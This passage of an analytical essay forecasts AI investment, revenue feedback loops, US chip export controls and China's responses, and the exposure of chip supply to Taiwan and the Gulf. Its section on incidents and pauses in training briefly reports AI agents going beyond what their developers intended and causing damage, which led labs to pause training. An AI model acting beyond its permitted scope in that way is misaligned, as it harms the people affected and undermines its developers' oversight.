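The comparison also sets one year's revenue against equipment that works for several years, which makes it stricter than it looks. If the equipment bought in 2024 lasts five years, it has to bring in $120 billion a year, about what OpenAI and Anthropic earn now. But the same revenue also has to pay for later purchases, and adding only those made in 2026 raises the requirement to $420 billion a year. Other companies' AI revenue covers part of the difference, though an analyst has to leave out what cloud companies earn from OpenAI and Anthropic to avoid counting the same money twice.

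Strong revenue doesn't prove that customers are getting their money's worth, because a firm may spend heavily on AI for a year or two before noticing that its profits haven't risen. If enough firms report weak returns, AI revenue could fall while the systems continue to improve. According to Anthropic's prospectus, customers who spent $100 a year earlier were spending about $900 by September 2026, which suggests some enthusiasm. However, its five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue, so revenue could fall noticeably if a few of them were disappointed. OpenAI has a different weakness, which is that only 8.5 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users pay for it. The company has begun to sell advertising, so far at a rate of $3 billion a year.

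### Other forecasts of revenue and technology

In *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, the podcaster Dwarkesh (2025) made a simpler forecast by extrapolating revenue without an explicit model of the feedback loop. OpenAI and Anthropic were on track to earn $20 billion in 2025, and their revenue had been tripling annually, so he thought $400 billion a year was plausible by the end of the decade. His extrapolation has held up so far. Another tripling would have meant $60 billion in 2026, which the two companies should comfortably exceed, since they earned $27 billion in the third quarter alone.

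Cahn (2025), in *AI in 2026*, predicted delays for data centres and AGI but faster adoption by users. Revenue suggests he was right about adoption, and builders did face delays, as in Texas. But neither these delays nor any shortage of compute was severe enough to slow the other links in the feedback loop.

Semafor (2025) reviewed its predictions and found it had missed three developments: AI coding tools, cheap Chinese models, and circular funding, in which AI companies and their suppliers finance one another. Venture capitalists had expected insurance, health care and manufacturing to be the busiest markets. In hindsight, Semafor thought it obvious that the people who make AI would benefit from it first. Missing coding tools mattered more than misjudging some other industry would have, because coding tools earn revenue and also speed up AI research.

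OpenAI's forecast is the clearest recent example of holding technology fixed. Its revenue at the end of November was nearly 20 percent below its internal outlook, which implies that it had expected about $62 billion a year. Such a forecast has to assume how customers will receive the next model. OpenAI missed its target even though its staff knew more about GPT-6.2 than any outside analyst could.

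### The loop in reverse

The same links can turn a disappointment into a decline. *KOSPI's 7-day rally derailed by OpenAI revenue concerns* (Park, 2026) reports that South Korea's main share index closed down 5.01 percent on 4 December 2026, after the news about OpenAI's revenue. Samsung and SK hynix, which make most of the memory for AI chips, each lost more than 6 percent. UA.News' *Південнокорейський фондовий індекс KOSPI впав на 5,01%* cites an analyst at Mirae Asset Securities who said that investors feared weaker investment in data centres. He also mentioned profit-taking, which is plausible because the index had risen almost 20 percent in the previous seven sessions, according to VietnamPlus' *Cổ phiếu công nghệ châu Á giảm mạnh*. One day's fall is weak evidence about the industry, but it shows how quickly lower expectations for OpenAI can spread to Korean chipmakers.

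Orders for compute change more slowly because companies sign contracts years ahead. OpenAI has committed to buying about $750 billion of compute by the end of the decade. Spread evenly over four years, this would be about $190 billion a year, almost four times its present revenue. In September, *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) put Anthropic's commitments at $518 billion, most of which it can't cancel. A later *New York Times* count reached $807 billion, including agreements that depend on conditions such as how much capacity suppliers deliver.

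These contracts delay the reverse loop and could then make it more severe. A company whose sales stall still receives, and pays for, the computing power it ordered, so its capability may keep improving for a year or two while its losses grow. If it runs out of money, its suppliers suddenly lose a large customer. OpenAI and Anthropic both have substantial reserves to prevent this. OpenAI had over $130 billion at the end of September, enough to cover about three years of operating losses at the third-quarter rate, though its computing bills are due to rise. Anthropic had $131 billion before its share sale, by thezvi's count, and then raised another $81 billion.

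Debt gives borrowers less time to recover, and some hyperscalers already spend more than their operations bring in. Dubach warned in *AI Capex Arms Race* that Alphabet's free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, might fall from $73 billion to about $8 billion in 2026. The Information describes capital, rather than compute, as the main bottleneck for builders.

Chips also make poor collateral. Cahn noted in 2024 that Nvidia's next processor would offer 2.5 times the performance for 25 percent more money, or twice the performance per dollar. Suppose a bank lends $10 billion to buy chips, to be repaid in equal installments over five years, and a new generation halves the value of the old chips after two years. The borrower still owes $6 billion, but the chips would sell for only $5 billion. They would sell for even less if other borrowers were selling at the same time. In a shortage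 like the one in 2026, old chips can hold their value much better, so the bank's risk is greatest when demand falls.

The margin for error is small even if demand doesn't fall. *Infinite Demand vs. Capital Velocity*, from the newsletter interestingengineering, discusses a rule of thumb that a gigawatt of computing brings in $10 billion a year. Jensen Huang of Nvidia has estimated that a gigawatt can cost up to $50 billion to build. At those figures, the owner needs five years to recover the construction cost, even ignoring the cost of electricity and staff, and may have to replace the chips by then.

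Suppliers who fund their customers strengthen the loop in both upturns and downturns. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company that spends it on the chipmaker's products, the chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales, although no user has paid for anything. Higher sales raise its share price and make the next investment easier. If its share price falls, it can invest less, so it sells fewer chips. Some of Anthropic's suppliers, including Google and Amazon, are also its shareholders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of one class of its shares as mainly "strategic business partners". These partners may have good reasons to invest, but their spending and the demand for chips aren't independent signs of strength.

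### The telecom boom and bust of 1996–2002

Investors have seen this kind of feedback drive both a boom and a bust before. After the United States opened its telephone markets to competition in 1996, companies such as WorldCom, Global Crossing and Qwest raised enormous sums to lay fibre-optic cable. Industry executives claimed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, but the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, then at AT&T, found that it was doubling roughly once a year. Over three years, traffic would grow about 2,000-fold at the first rate and 8-fold at the second, so most of a network built for the first rate would be unused.

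The surplus worsened when engineers learned to send many colours of light through a single fibre, which multiplied the capacity of cable already in the ground. A forecaster who counted only cables would have missed most of the new supply. Equipment makers, including Lucent and Nortel, lent money to the network companies that bought their products. When share prices fell and lenders withdrew, the equipment makers lost their orders and many of their loans at the same time. Global Crossing and WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002, and WorldCom turned out to have falsified its accounts.

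The AI boom resembles the telecom boom in its debt, its supplier finance and the risk that better technology will reduce the need for equipment. The biggest difference is how much of the capacity customers use. Much of the fibre went unused, whereas the AI industry was short of memory and power in late 2026, and its revenue had grown severalfold in a year. The largest AI spenders also have profitable businesses to fall back on, which most of the new telecom companies lacked.

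Other differences make AI more vulnerable. Cable lasts for decades, so later companies could buy it cheaply and use it, but AI chips lose much of their value within a few years, and a buyer who waited for demand to return would find little worth using. Internet traffic also kept growing through the telecom bust because the network was already built. AI capability has depended on increasing amounts of compute, so a collapse in investment would probably slow progress unless better algorithms compensated.

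### Incidents and pauses in training

Feedback can also slow growth. More capable AI agents can do more damage when they go beyond what their developers intended, and that damage gives developers and governments a reason to slow down. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training after incidents involving their own models. According to the Indian Express, Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, even as it raced to meet growing demand.

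The two-lead equations can represent this with one change of sign. Let x be how far capability is above its trend, and let y now be how much restraint developers and governments apply beyond the usual amount:

dx/dt = −0.2x − 0.9y

dy/dt = 0.9x − 0.2y

Unusually fast progress leads to more restraint, which pushes capability below its trend, and restraint then relaxes. A full cycle takes 2π/0.9, or about seven years, and each cycle is about a quarter the size of the one before. With links of these signs, the disturbance dies out however strong the links are. A forecaster who extends the rate of progress during a surge or a pause in a straight line will miss the reversal that follows.

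Occasional short pauses don't change much. If a company's training compute grows fourfold a year, a one-month pause puts it one month behind, which is about 12 percent growth in compute. The effect becomes large if more capable models require longer pauses. If a company paused for one month in the first year, two in the second, four in the third and eight in the fourth, it would be paused for two thirds of the fourth year.

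Competition weakens this restraint. A company that pauses alone gives its rivals time to win its customers and the revenue that would fund the next model. On thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators working inside the company but will slow down further only if the rest of the industry does too. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that the broker Wedbush doesn't expect a letter on safety from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to change the company's revenue or need for compute much in the near term. Dangerous capabilities can also bring in revenue, so they may attract investment as well as prompt restraint. OpenAI, for example, is preparing to sell models specialised for cybersecurity.

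### Plateau or bust in late 2026

In November 2026, UBS thought project delays, lower prices and mergers were more likely than a broad collapse in AI spending. The bank would regard weaker demand for computing, slower growth in AI revenue, or tighter finance for the major technology companies as evidence of lasting trouble (Asianet Newsable, 2026).

By early December, OpenAI's revenue had been flat for two months, which met the second condition. The reason might only be that customers preferred a competitor's model. Anthropic's growth had slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third, partly because of competition from OpenAI, and thezvi expected it to pick up again in the fourth. If it does, OpenAI's revenue stalled mainly because it lost market share, but if Anthropic's revenue is also flat, the problem is industry-wide.

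Financing has also tightened, though less clearly. OpenAI postponed its share sale until 2027 and is now seeking at most $20 billion more in capital. Traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates, which would make debt more expensive for every builder. But Anthropic completed the largest public offering in history, and its shares recovered from a poor start to trade 45 percent above their listing price.

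NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check* argues that a long slowdown at OpenAI wouldn't necessarily cause a collapse in demand for chips. Other companies might take OpenAI's unwanted capacity, at a lower price if necessary. UBS's expectation of repricing and mergers fits this outcome. Lenders and shareholders could lose a great deal while most of the computing power stayed in use under new owners. The forecast for capability in 2027 would change little, because suppliers have already begun to build most of that year's capacity. The damage would appear in 2028 and later, if investors who had lost money refused to pay for the next generation of data centres.

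## Export controls and the responses they provoke

A strategic response is a change of behaviour that reacts to, or anticipates, what someone else does. A lender might stop funding data centres after a bad year, and governments and companies also act on what they expect others to do next. Strategic responses make policy hard to forecast because people who stand to lose from a rule start working around it, often before it takes effect.

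American controls on chip sales to China are the best-documented case in AI. The US government has changed them at least once a year since October 2022, and each time Chinese companies, their suppliers or the Chinese government have responded in a new way. A forecaster who only subtracts the banned chips from China's supply leaves out these responses.

### The Lucas critique

Robert Lucas's warning about economic models, now known as the Lucas critique, explains why past data can't settle what a new control will achieve. In the data economists had in the 1960s, unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, so a government might have hoped to create jobs by accepting more inflation. But once workers and firms expected higher inflation, they built it into wages and prices, and unemployment rose again. In simplified form, Lucas's argument is that

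y = F(x, θ(λ))

Here y is the outcome, x is what the government does this year, λ is the rule people believe it follows, and θ is how they behave given that rule. Old data can be used to estimate θ only under the old rule. They can show the effect of a small change in x, but not the effect of a change in λ, because θ changes too.

For chip controls, the behaviour that matters is how much of the lost supply Chinese companies replace:

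net loss = (1 − s) × blocked compute

If controls block a million chips and buyers find substitutes for 300,000 of them, the substitution rate, s, is 0.3 and the net loss is 700,000 chips. Estimates of s made while Chinese companies could rent chips abroad will be too high once that route closes, and those made just after a ban will be too low for later years because new factories take time to build. If s exceeds 1, China has more compute than it would have had without the controls.

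### Moves and countermoves, 2022 to 2025

The restrictions began on 7 October 2022, according to *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department. BIS required licences for advanced AI chips, computers containing them, and equipment for making advanced chips. A chip needed a licence if it was both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia reduced the data exchange speed and sold China two slightly modified chips, the A800 and the H800.

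A year later BIS replaced its data-exchange test with a test of performance density, roughly a chip's processing power relative to its size. It also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to stop shipments through third parties, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20, which was much slower at training models but good at running them. TBPN Digest's *Institute for Progress researcher US export controls on H20 chips were overdue* (2025), a summary of an interview, puts 2024 shipments of the H20 at over a million.

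Chinese companies could also rent remote access to chips they couldn't buy. BIS had decided in 2009 that access to computers over the internet was not an export, and repeated this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the world's top importers of AI chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes this to data centres that investors built there to serve Chinese customers. A forecaster who tracked only chip sales to China would have seen demand collapse, even though much of it had moved to Southeast Asia.

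In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory to the controlled goods. It wanted to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its chip industry, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* (2024). In January 2025 BIS gave foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs, stricter duties to check their customers. The Biden administration also published the AI Diffusion Rule that month, which required licences worldwide and set quotas for many countries. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, before companies had to comply. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) reports that BIS warned cloud providers about training models for Chinese companies but did not forbid it.

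Export controls can change trade before they take effect if companies expect them. In April 2025 Chinese companies ordered another 1.3 million H20s, and BIS moved to block the orders. One Hong Kong importer had handled $8.7 million of restricted chips on a single day in March, probably to get ahead of the April restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. Such stockpiling can mislead forecasters, because the rush looks like growing demand and the later fall in orders looks like a shortage, even if warehouses are full.

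The US allowed H20 sales again that summer, but by then Beijing had begun to discourage companies from buying the chips. In September 2025 BIS extended its blacklist to any company at least half owned by blacklisted firms. China refines most of the world's rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and chipmaking machines, and in October it responded with sweeping export controls on these metals. After trade talks, both governments suspended their measures for a year. Swanson (2025) records the American suspension in *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*. Anyone forecasting US policy only from the mood in Washington would have failed to predict this retreat.

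### DeepSeek and the price of Nvidia shares

In January 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones. The company had put the cost of training its underlying model at about $6 million, while American companies were spending tens of millions, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. DeepSeek reached its estimate by multiplying 2.8 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, and said that it covered only the final training run, not earlier experiments. The chips were H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rule, so DeepSeek's success owed something to a gap in the controls as well as to clever engineering.

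On 27 January Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value, the largest one-day loss in the history of the American stock market. Many investors reasoned that if a good model needed far less compute, AI companies would buy fewer chips. This assumes that people use AI just as much when it becomes cheaper. If the cost of a task falls by a factor of k, then

new spending / old spending = k^(η − 1)

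where η, the price elasticity, is the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1 percent. After a tenfold fall in cost, spending halves if η is 0.7 and doubles if η is 1.3.

AI capex almost doubled from 2025 to 2026, by UBS's figures, although investors had feared it would fall. The increase doesn't measure η because it had other causes, including the price of memory.

It was also too early to conclude that China had caught up. Almost two years later, its best models were still about six months behind, according to 80,000 Hours, and the United States had about 16 times as much AI computing power. Chan told a House committee that limited compute is one reason Chinese labs work so hard on efficiency, so this work is also a response to the controls. But efficiency can't close the gap by itself, because DeepSeek published its methods and American labs can apply them to many more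 chips.

### The H200 and Beijing's refusal

In December 2025 Donald Trump announced that the United States would allow sales to China of the H200, a faster chip than the H20. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security began to consider licence applications case by case, according to its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). The conditions, published in the Federal Register, limit shipments to half of what the seller supplies to US customers and require buyers to prevent unauthorised companies from using the chips remotely.

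Before these sales could begin, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, calculated that with no exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China. Unrestricted H200 sales would cut that advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times, depending partly on Chinese demand.

The Chinese government then in effect blocked H200 imports to help domestic chipmakers, according to Hindustan Times, though a large number of the chips are said to be in Hong Kong. Beijing made exceptions for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, but Nvidia officially shipped no new AI chips to Chinese customers in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (2026). The Institute for Progress had modelled only what could happen if Washington allowed the exports. Forecasting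 what would happen also required estimating the probability that Beijing would block them.

Two of the companies, ByteDance and Alibaba, tried to get around both governments by applying to install 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. BIS returned the applications without a decision.

### Where China's compute comes from

Nobody has an exact count of Chinese compute. Analysts usually measure it in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. This measure ignores differences in memory and software. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, added up known and suspected supplies in April 2026. A companion article worked backwards from what Chinese models need. Both estimates were about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but ChinaTalk was confident only that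 the true figure was within a factor of ten of that.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Documented cases alone came to nearly 300,000, about a quarter of what China had obtained from legal imports and domestic factories together. Across the 90 percent range, smuggled chips would make up between a fifth and more than half of China's total.

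Later estimates distinguish rented from smuggled compute.

| Source | Total (H100-equivalents) | Rented abroad | Smuggled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, end of 2025 | About 2 million | Not given | About a third |
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | 2.8 million | More than a third | Not given |
| Institute for Progress, autumn 2026 | 4.6 million | Nearly a quarter | A fifth |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | Not given | About a fifth | Not given |

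The analysts used different counting methods, which partly explains the rise in the totals. ChinaTalk's November figures come from *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, which also estimates that rented chips make up a third of the compute in clusters large enough to train the most advanced models. That third is equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s.

Customs records are of little help in measuring the flow of restricted chips to China. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) of the nonprofit C4ADS used trade and procurement records to trace the routes these chips take. Tom's Hardware reports that the 2022 to 2025 shipments she could identify through Vietnam, India and Malaysia were worth only $13.4 million, yet one importer whose ownership she examined had brought in $4.6 billion of chips.

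Before the latest American rule, the Institute for Progress expected China's total computing power to reach 8.8 million H100-equivalents in 2027, with 2.8 million of them rented, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian report. On these figures, if a perfectly enforced ban on renting removed every rented chip and China replaced none, its growth would slow but not stop, because it would still have 6 million, 30 percent more than in autumn 2026.

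### The rule of 16 November 2026

BIS released its rule on rented compute on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. The official text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), contains these provisions:

- Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know that it will give a "significant volume" of compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Subsidiaries of such companies count as well.
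- A data centre that starts serving these customers later needs a licence too.
- Data centres that already serve them must obtain a licence within 90 days or face future export restrictions.
- Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States and the seller reports the sale.
- Foreign foundries and chip packagers have fewer ways to show that an advanced chip designed in China falls outside the controls.
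- Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products to show people, are exempt from the licence requirement for data centres.

The rule also formally abolishes the AI Diffusion Rule. A "significant volume" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That is about 758 H100s, counted across all linked data centres. Chinese companies would need almost 1,600 separate sites to rent 1.2 million H100-equivalents without passing the threshold, and none of those sites would be large enough to train a leading model.

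The rule is weak in that it leaves out data centres inside the United States, and BIS hasn't said what it will consider when it reviews a licence. The exemption for recommender systems could also become an important weakness. DayOne, which runs the two largest sites in the Malaysian state of Johor, gets 69 percent of its revenue from one customer that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Officials would have to verify that such a customer used the chips to rank videos and not to train a chatbot.

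UBS estimated that the rule could affect 5 to 10 percent of AI demand in 2027, according to Asianet Newsable. Applied to the bank's $1.4 trillion forecast for AI capex, that would be $70 billion to $140 billion. UBS expected American chipmakers to lose far less, because other customers would take the capacity. While chips are scarce, a control can therefore hurt China considerably and barely change total investment. The bank was more concerned about spending and earnings in 2028.

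### How many months the rule buys

ChinaTalk modelled how much later Chinese companies would reach a given amount of frontier compute. In its model, every 10 percentage points of rented compute that the rule actually blocks add a little over a month to the delay by the end of 2028. The six months in the article's title correspond to blocking roughly half of rented compute.

A six-month delay in compute sets capability back by less than six months. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites an Institute for Progress estimate that a 16-fold advantage in training compute would put American models about 13 months ahead. Chinese labs recover around half of that lead through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months if all four count equally. The institute forecasts that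 Chinese compute will grow 1.9-fold in a year, so a six-month delay amounts to slightly less than half a doubling, or about a month and a half of capability, and less if distillation continues. This rough calculation suggests that the rule would not widen the gap much without other measures.

American companies have supplied some of that help by cracking down on distillation. Some labs may also suffer far more than average. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that the time between major releases at Moonshot, a start-up that relies heavily on rented chips, could grow from six months to more than a year if it lost all overseas access. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to have stockpiles of Nvidia chips, and they have income from other businesses. Start-ups such as Moonshot and DeepSeek make no profit and depend on new releases to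 raise money, so a shortage of compute can also leave them short of capital.

### Two predictions from June 2026

In June Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Fable, then Anthropic's most advanced public model, in early 2027. Tang Jie, who runs the Chinese lab Z.ai, answered that it "won't take that long". With the usual lag of about six months, counted from June, a Chinese company would match Fable in December 2026, so Tang's answer was close to the existing trend and Musk's date was slightly later.

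The trend depended on rented chips and on distillation, and American companies and officials later restricted both. In the exchange as Hindustan Times reports it, neither man attached a condition about policy. They also didn't define what would count as matching Fable, so people may disagree about the result.

Z.ai had planned to release its own next model, GLM-5.5, in November, but by late that month it was behind schedule. One source told Reuters that the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rule took effect only on 19 November, so it can't easily explain the whole delay. Data centres already serving Chinese customers also have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. A model due in early 2027 may have finished most of its training by then, and either prediction could still come true. The rule should affect later models more.

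### Do controls slow China or speed up its chip industry?

Supporters of controls point to how far behind Chinese chipmakers remain. Feith, in *AI American Dream*, cites an estimate that Huawei will make chips equivalent to 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s in 2026, compared with 6.89 million for the United States. Cottier (2026) found in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2. Chris McGuire, a former US official, argued in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that Huawei is probably stuck with 7-nanometre technology because it can't get better equipment, so its chips will improve slowly. Only two of 22 notable models developed in China by 2025 had been trained on Chinese chips, according to Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera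 daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026).

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and others who oppose tighter controls reply that a ban forces Chinese customers to fund Huawei's development. Huawei took a fifth of the Chinese market for AI processors in 2025, about double its share two years earlier. In December 2025, TrendForce forecast that domestic companies would supply about 50 percent of the high-end AI chips sold in China in 2026. It now expects almost 90 percent, while UBS does not expect that share until 2028. Huawei has also brought forward a training chip by nine months, to early 2027.

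Market share is a poor measure of self-sufficiency because it also rises when imports fall. TrendForce estimates that domestic chips made up 45 percent of China's sales in 2025 and expects their shipments to grow by at least 83 percent in 2026. If these percentages refer to units, then for every 100 chips sold in 2025, Chinese companies sold 45 and would sell about 82 in 2026. If those 82 were 90 percent of the market, the total would be only about 92, so China would be buying fewer chips overall, and on average worse ones.

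It is also unclear how much of the growth in Chinese production the controls caused. Beijing set up a national fund to invest in chipmaking in 2014, eight years before the first rule. In *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, the Institute for Progress argued that H200 sales would do little to slow the drive for self-sufficiency, and Beijing's refusal to import the chips supports this view. But Chinese leaders may have refused partly because they had learned from three years of controls not to depend on American suppliers. If so, the controls changed Chinese behaviour in the way Lucas described, and a concession in 2026 couldn't bring back the behaviour of 2021.

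### Why the answer depends on the horizon

Both sides can be right about different years, because each control and each response to it takes a different amount of time to work. The delays below are approximate.

| Control | Effect on China's supply | Main responses |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | New purchases stop at once, but installed chips and stockpiles last for years | Smuggling and renting, within months |
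| Rented compute | Working capacity can disappear within months | Other providers, within months, or domestic chips, over several years |
| Chipmaking equipment | Existing factories keep running, but later ones make fewer and worse chips | Chinese-made equipment, over many years |

Suppose export controls block compute equivalent to a million H100s every year, and China replaces 20 percent of that in the first year, 50 percent in the second, and 80, 110 and 140 percent in the next three. From the fourth year, China gains more compute each year than it would have without controls. But it falls 1.5 million H100s behind in the first three years, and after five years it is still a million behind. If it continues to replace 140 percent, it makes up the shortfall during the eighth year, by which time the oldest chips will be obsolete.

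Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) estimated the ratio of American to Chinese compute under two policies. In one, Washington lets Chinese companies rent chips through American cloud companies. In the other, it strictly enforces limits on renting and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences.

| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
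| Renting through American companies | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

The smallest US lead in 2030 under strict enforcement is the same as the largest under the softer policy, so on these figures strict controls would leave the United States at least as far ahead even if they guaranteed that Chinese production grew fast. An opponent of strict enforcement has to argue that it would make Chinese production grow faster than in Rhodium's optimistic case, that the harm comes after 2030, or that something other than the compute gap matters more, such as American revenue or the supply of rare earths.

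Which year matters most depends on how AI develops. Anthropic and many supporters of controls believe that AI may soon automate its own development and give whoever achieves this first a decisive lead, so they would accept a smaller gap later in exchange for a large one in 2027. Anthropic also argues that the United States can safely slow its own development only if China slows down too. Huang considers self-improving AI another step in ordinary progress. If he is right, the state of China's chip industry in the 2030s matters more. An analyst needs a forecast of AI capability to choose between their policies, and the chosen policy will affect that capability.

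### Companies with something to gain

Both camps include companies whose income depends on the outcome. Nvidia earns money from every chip it is allowed to sell, and Anthropic competes with Chinese labs that offer cheaper models. These interests don't make either argument wrong, but knowing them helps forecast which rules will pass and what exceptions they'll contain. TBPN Digest notes that a reported dinner between Huang and Trump preceded the White House's reversal of an early plan to restrict the H20, although the timing alone doesn't show that the dinner caused the reversal.

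The November rule also came after months of delay. Rhodium describes press reports that the Commerce Department paused an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of supplying Chinese customers with Nvidia chips, after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). After the affair became public in November, Huang resigned and the Commerce Department came under pressure to act. According to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (BIS, 2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. On 23 November the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed and six other entities in South-East Asia. ChinaTalk reported that Trump had by then persuaded Nvidia's board to reinstate Huang, and it doubted that the department would enforce the rule.

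A forecaster extrapolating from the scandal would predict a different policy from one extrapolating from the reinstatement, and Congress may decide the matter anyway. In The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia's tech ambitions*, an economist at Capital Economics expected December's defence bill to include compulsory chip tracking and further limits on remote access. She also thought Beijing might retaliate by tightening its controls on critical minerals.

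American companies that own data centres have less reason to object. They are exempt from the licence requirement for the five countries if their suppliers report the sales, and they could take over capacity that Chinese customers have to give up. Oracle had already cancelled a lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent in early November, after US officials expressed concern. The owners of data centres in Johor have more to lose, since much of their business arose in response to the earlier controls.

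### Evidence that would decide the dispute

Analysts would benefit most from a reliable count of Chinese compute, divided into legal imports, smuggled chips, rented chips and domestic production. BIS may soon have part of this data. Sellers must now report monthly on exempt shipments to the five countries, and exporters are expected to keep records of who uses the data centres they supply. If BIS published totals, along with the number of licences it grants, analysts could estimate how much compute the rule had stopped and how much had moved elsewhere. One consultant thinks it could move to places such as Japan or Kazakhstan.

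Prices can indicate how scarce chips are without a count of the chips themselves. In July 2026 Expansión cited a *Financial Times* report that black-market prices of American AI chips had doubled within months. Memory shortages were raising hardware prices everywhere, so the premium that buyers pay in Shenzhen over Tokyo is more useful than the Shenzhen price alone. If that premium falls while the controls stay in force, Chinese companies are finding substitutes, but if it grows, the controls are still binding.

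To test whether controls speed up self-sufficiency, researchers need figures for Huawei's output and for the share of its chips that work. CXMT, China's main memory maker, has started producing HBM3, a type of high-bandwidth memory that Korean companies began shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its HBM3 output is usable. A rise in production wouldn't be enough to show that the controls caused it, because Beijing was already subsidising the industry. The evidence would be stronger if production of advanced chips sped up after each tightening and production of older, unrestricted chips did not.

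Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the real benchmark would be the performance of models trained entirely on Chinese chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant, called 2027 a critical year for finding out whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs. If several labs release models trained entirely on Chinese chips and stay about six months behind American labs, controls on renting will have achieved little. If the lag grows to a year or more and Chinese chip production follows the path that analysts expected before November 2026, the case for controls will be much stronger, at least for the rest of this decade.

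## Shared exposure to Taiwan and the Gulf

Export controls give the United States leverage because so few places make advanced chips. That concentration also means a single war or blockade could hit the whole AI industry. Inputs have shared exposure when one event can damage several of them at once, even if they have no effect on one another.

Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) are a small example. Amazon divides each of its cloud regions into at least three zones with separate power, cooling and networks, so that the region keeps working if one fails. On 1 March 2026, a day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones knocked out two of the three UAE zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Losing both disrupted several of the country's largest banks. An engineer who assessed the zones one at a time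 would have missed this risk, because losing any single zone would have done little harm.

Adding up separate losses can also overstate the total. Suppose a war cuts the supply of chips by 60 percent and the money for data centres by 40 percent. Building falls by 60 percent, because chips are the binding constraint and builders can still pay for all the chips that remain. Adding the two losses would give 100 percent, which wrongly implies that building stops.

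In a feedback loop, by contrast, the inputs affect one another. To tell a feedback loop from shared exposure, a forecaster can ask what would happen if one input were safe. A company with large cash reserves can break a loop that depends on its lenders, but its cash won't get chips out of a blockaded port. A real crisis would probably involve both, with war causing the first losses and feedback adding to them.

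### The cost and likelihood of a Taiwan crisis

In 2024, Taiwan had 62 percent of the world's capacity to make the most advanced logic chips, the kind that process data, according to Bloomberg Economics (2026). This total includes capacity for phone and PC processors. Taiwan's share of leading AI chips is probably higher, because Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom all depend on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, while Intel and Samsung use much of the capacity outside Taiwan to make PC and phone processors.

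Bloomberg Economics described five courses that relations across the Taiwan Strait could take over five years. For three of them, it estimated these losses of GDP in the first year:

| Scenario | Likelihood | World | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China invades and the United States fights | Low for now, but rising | 9.6% | 6.6% | 11% |
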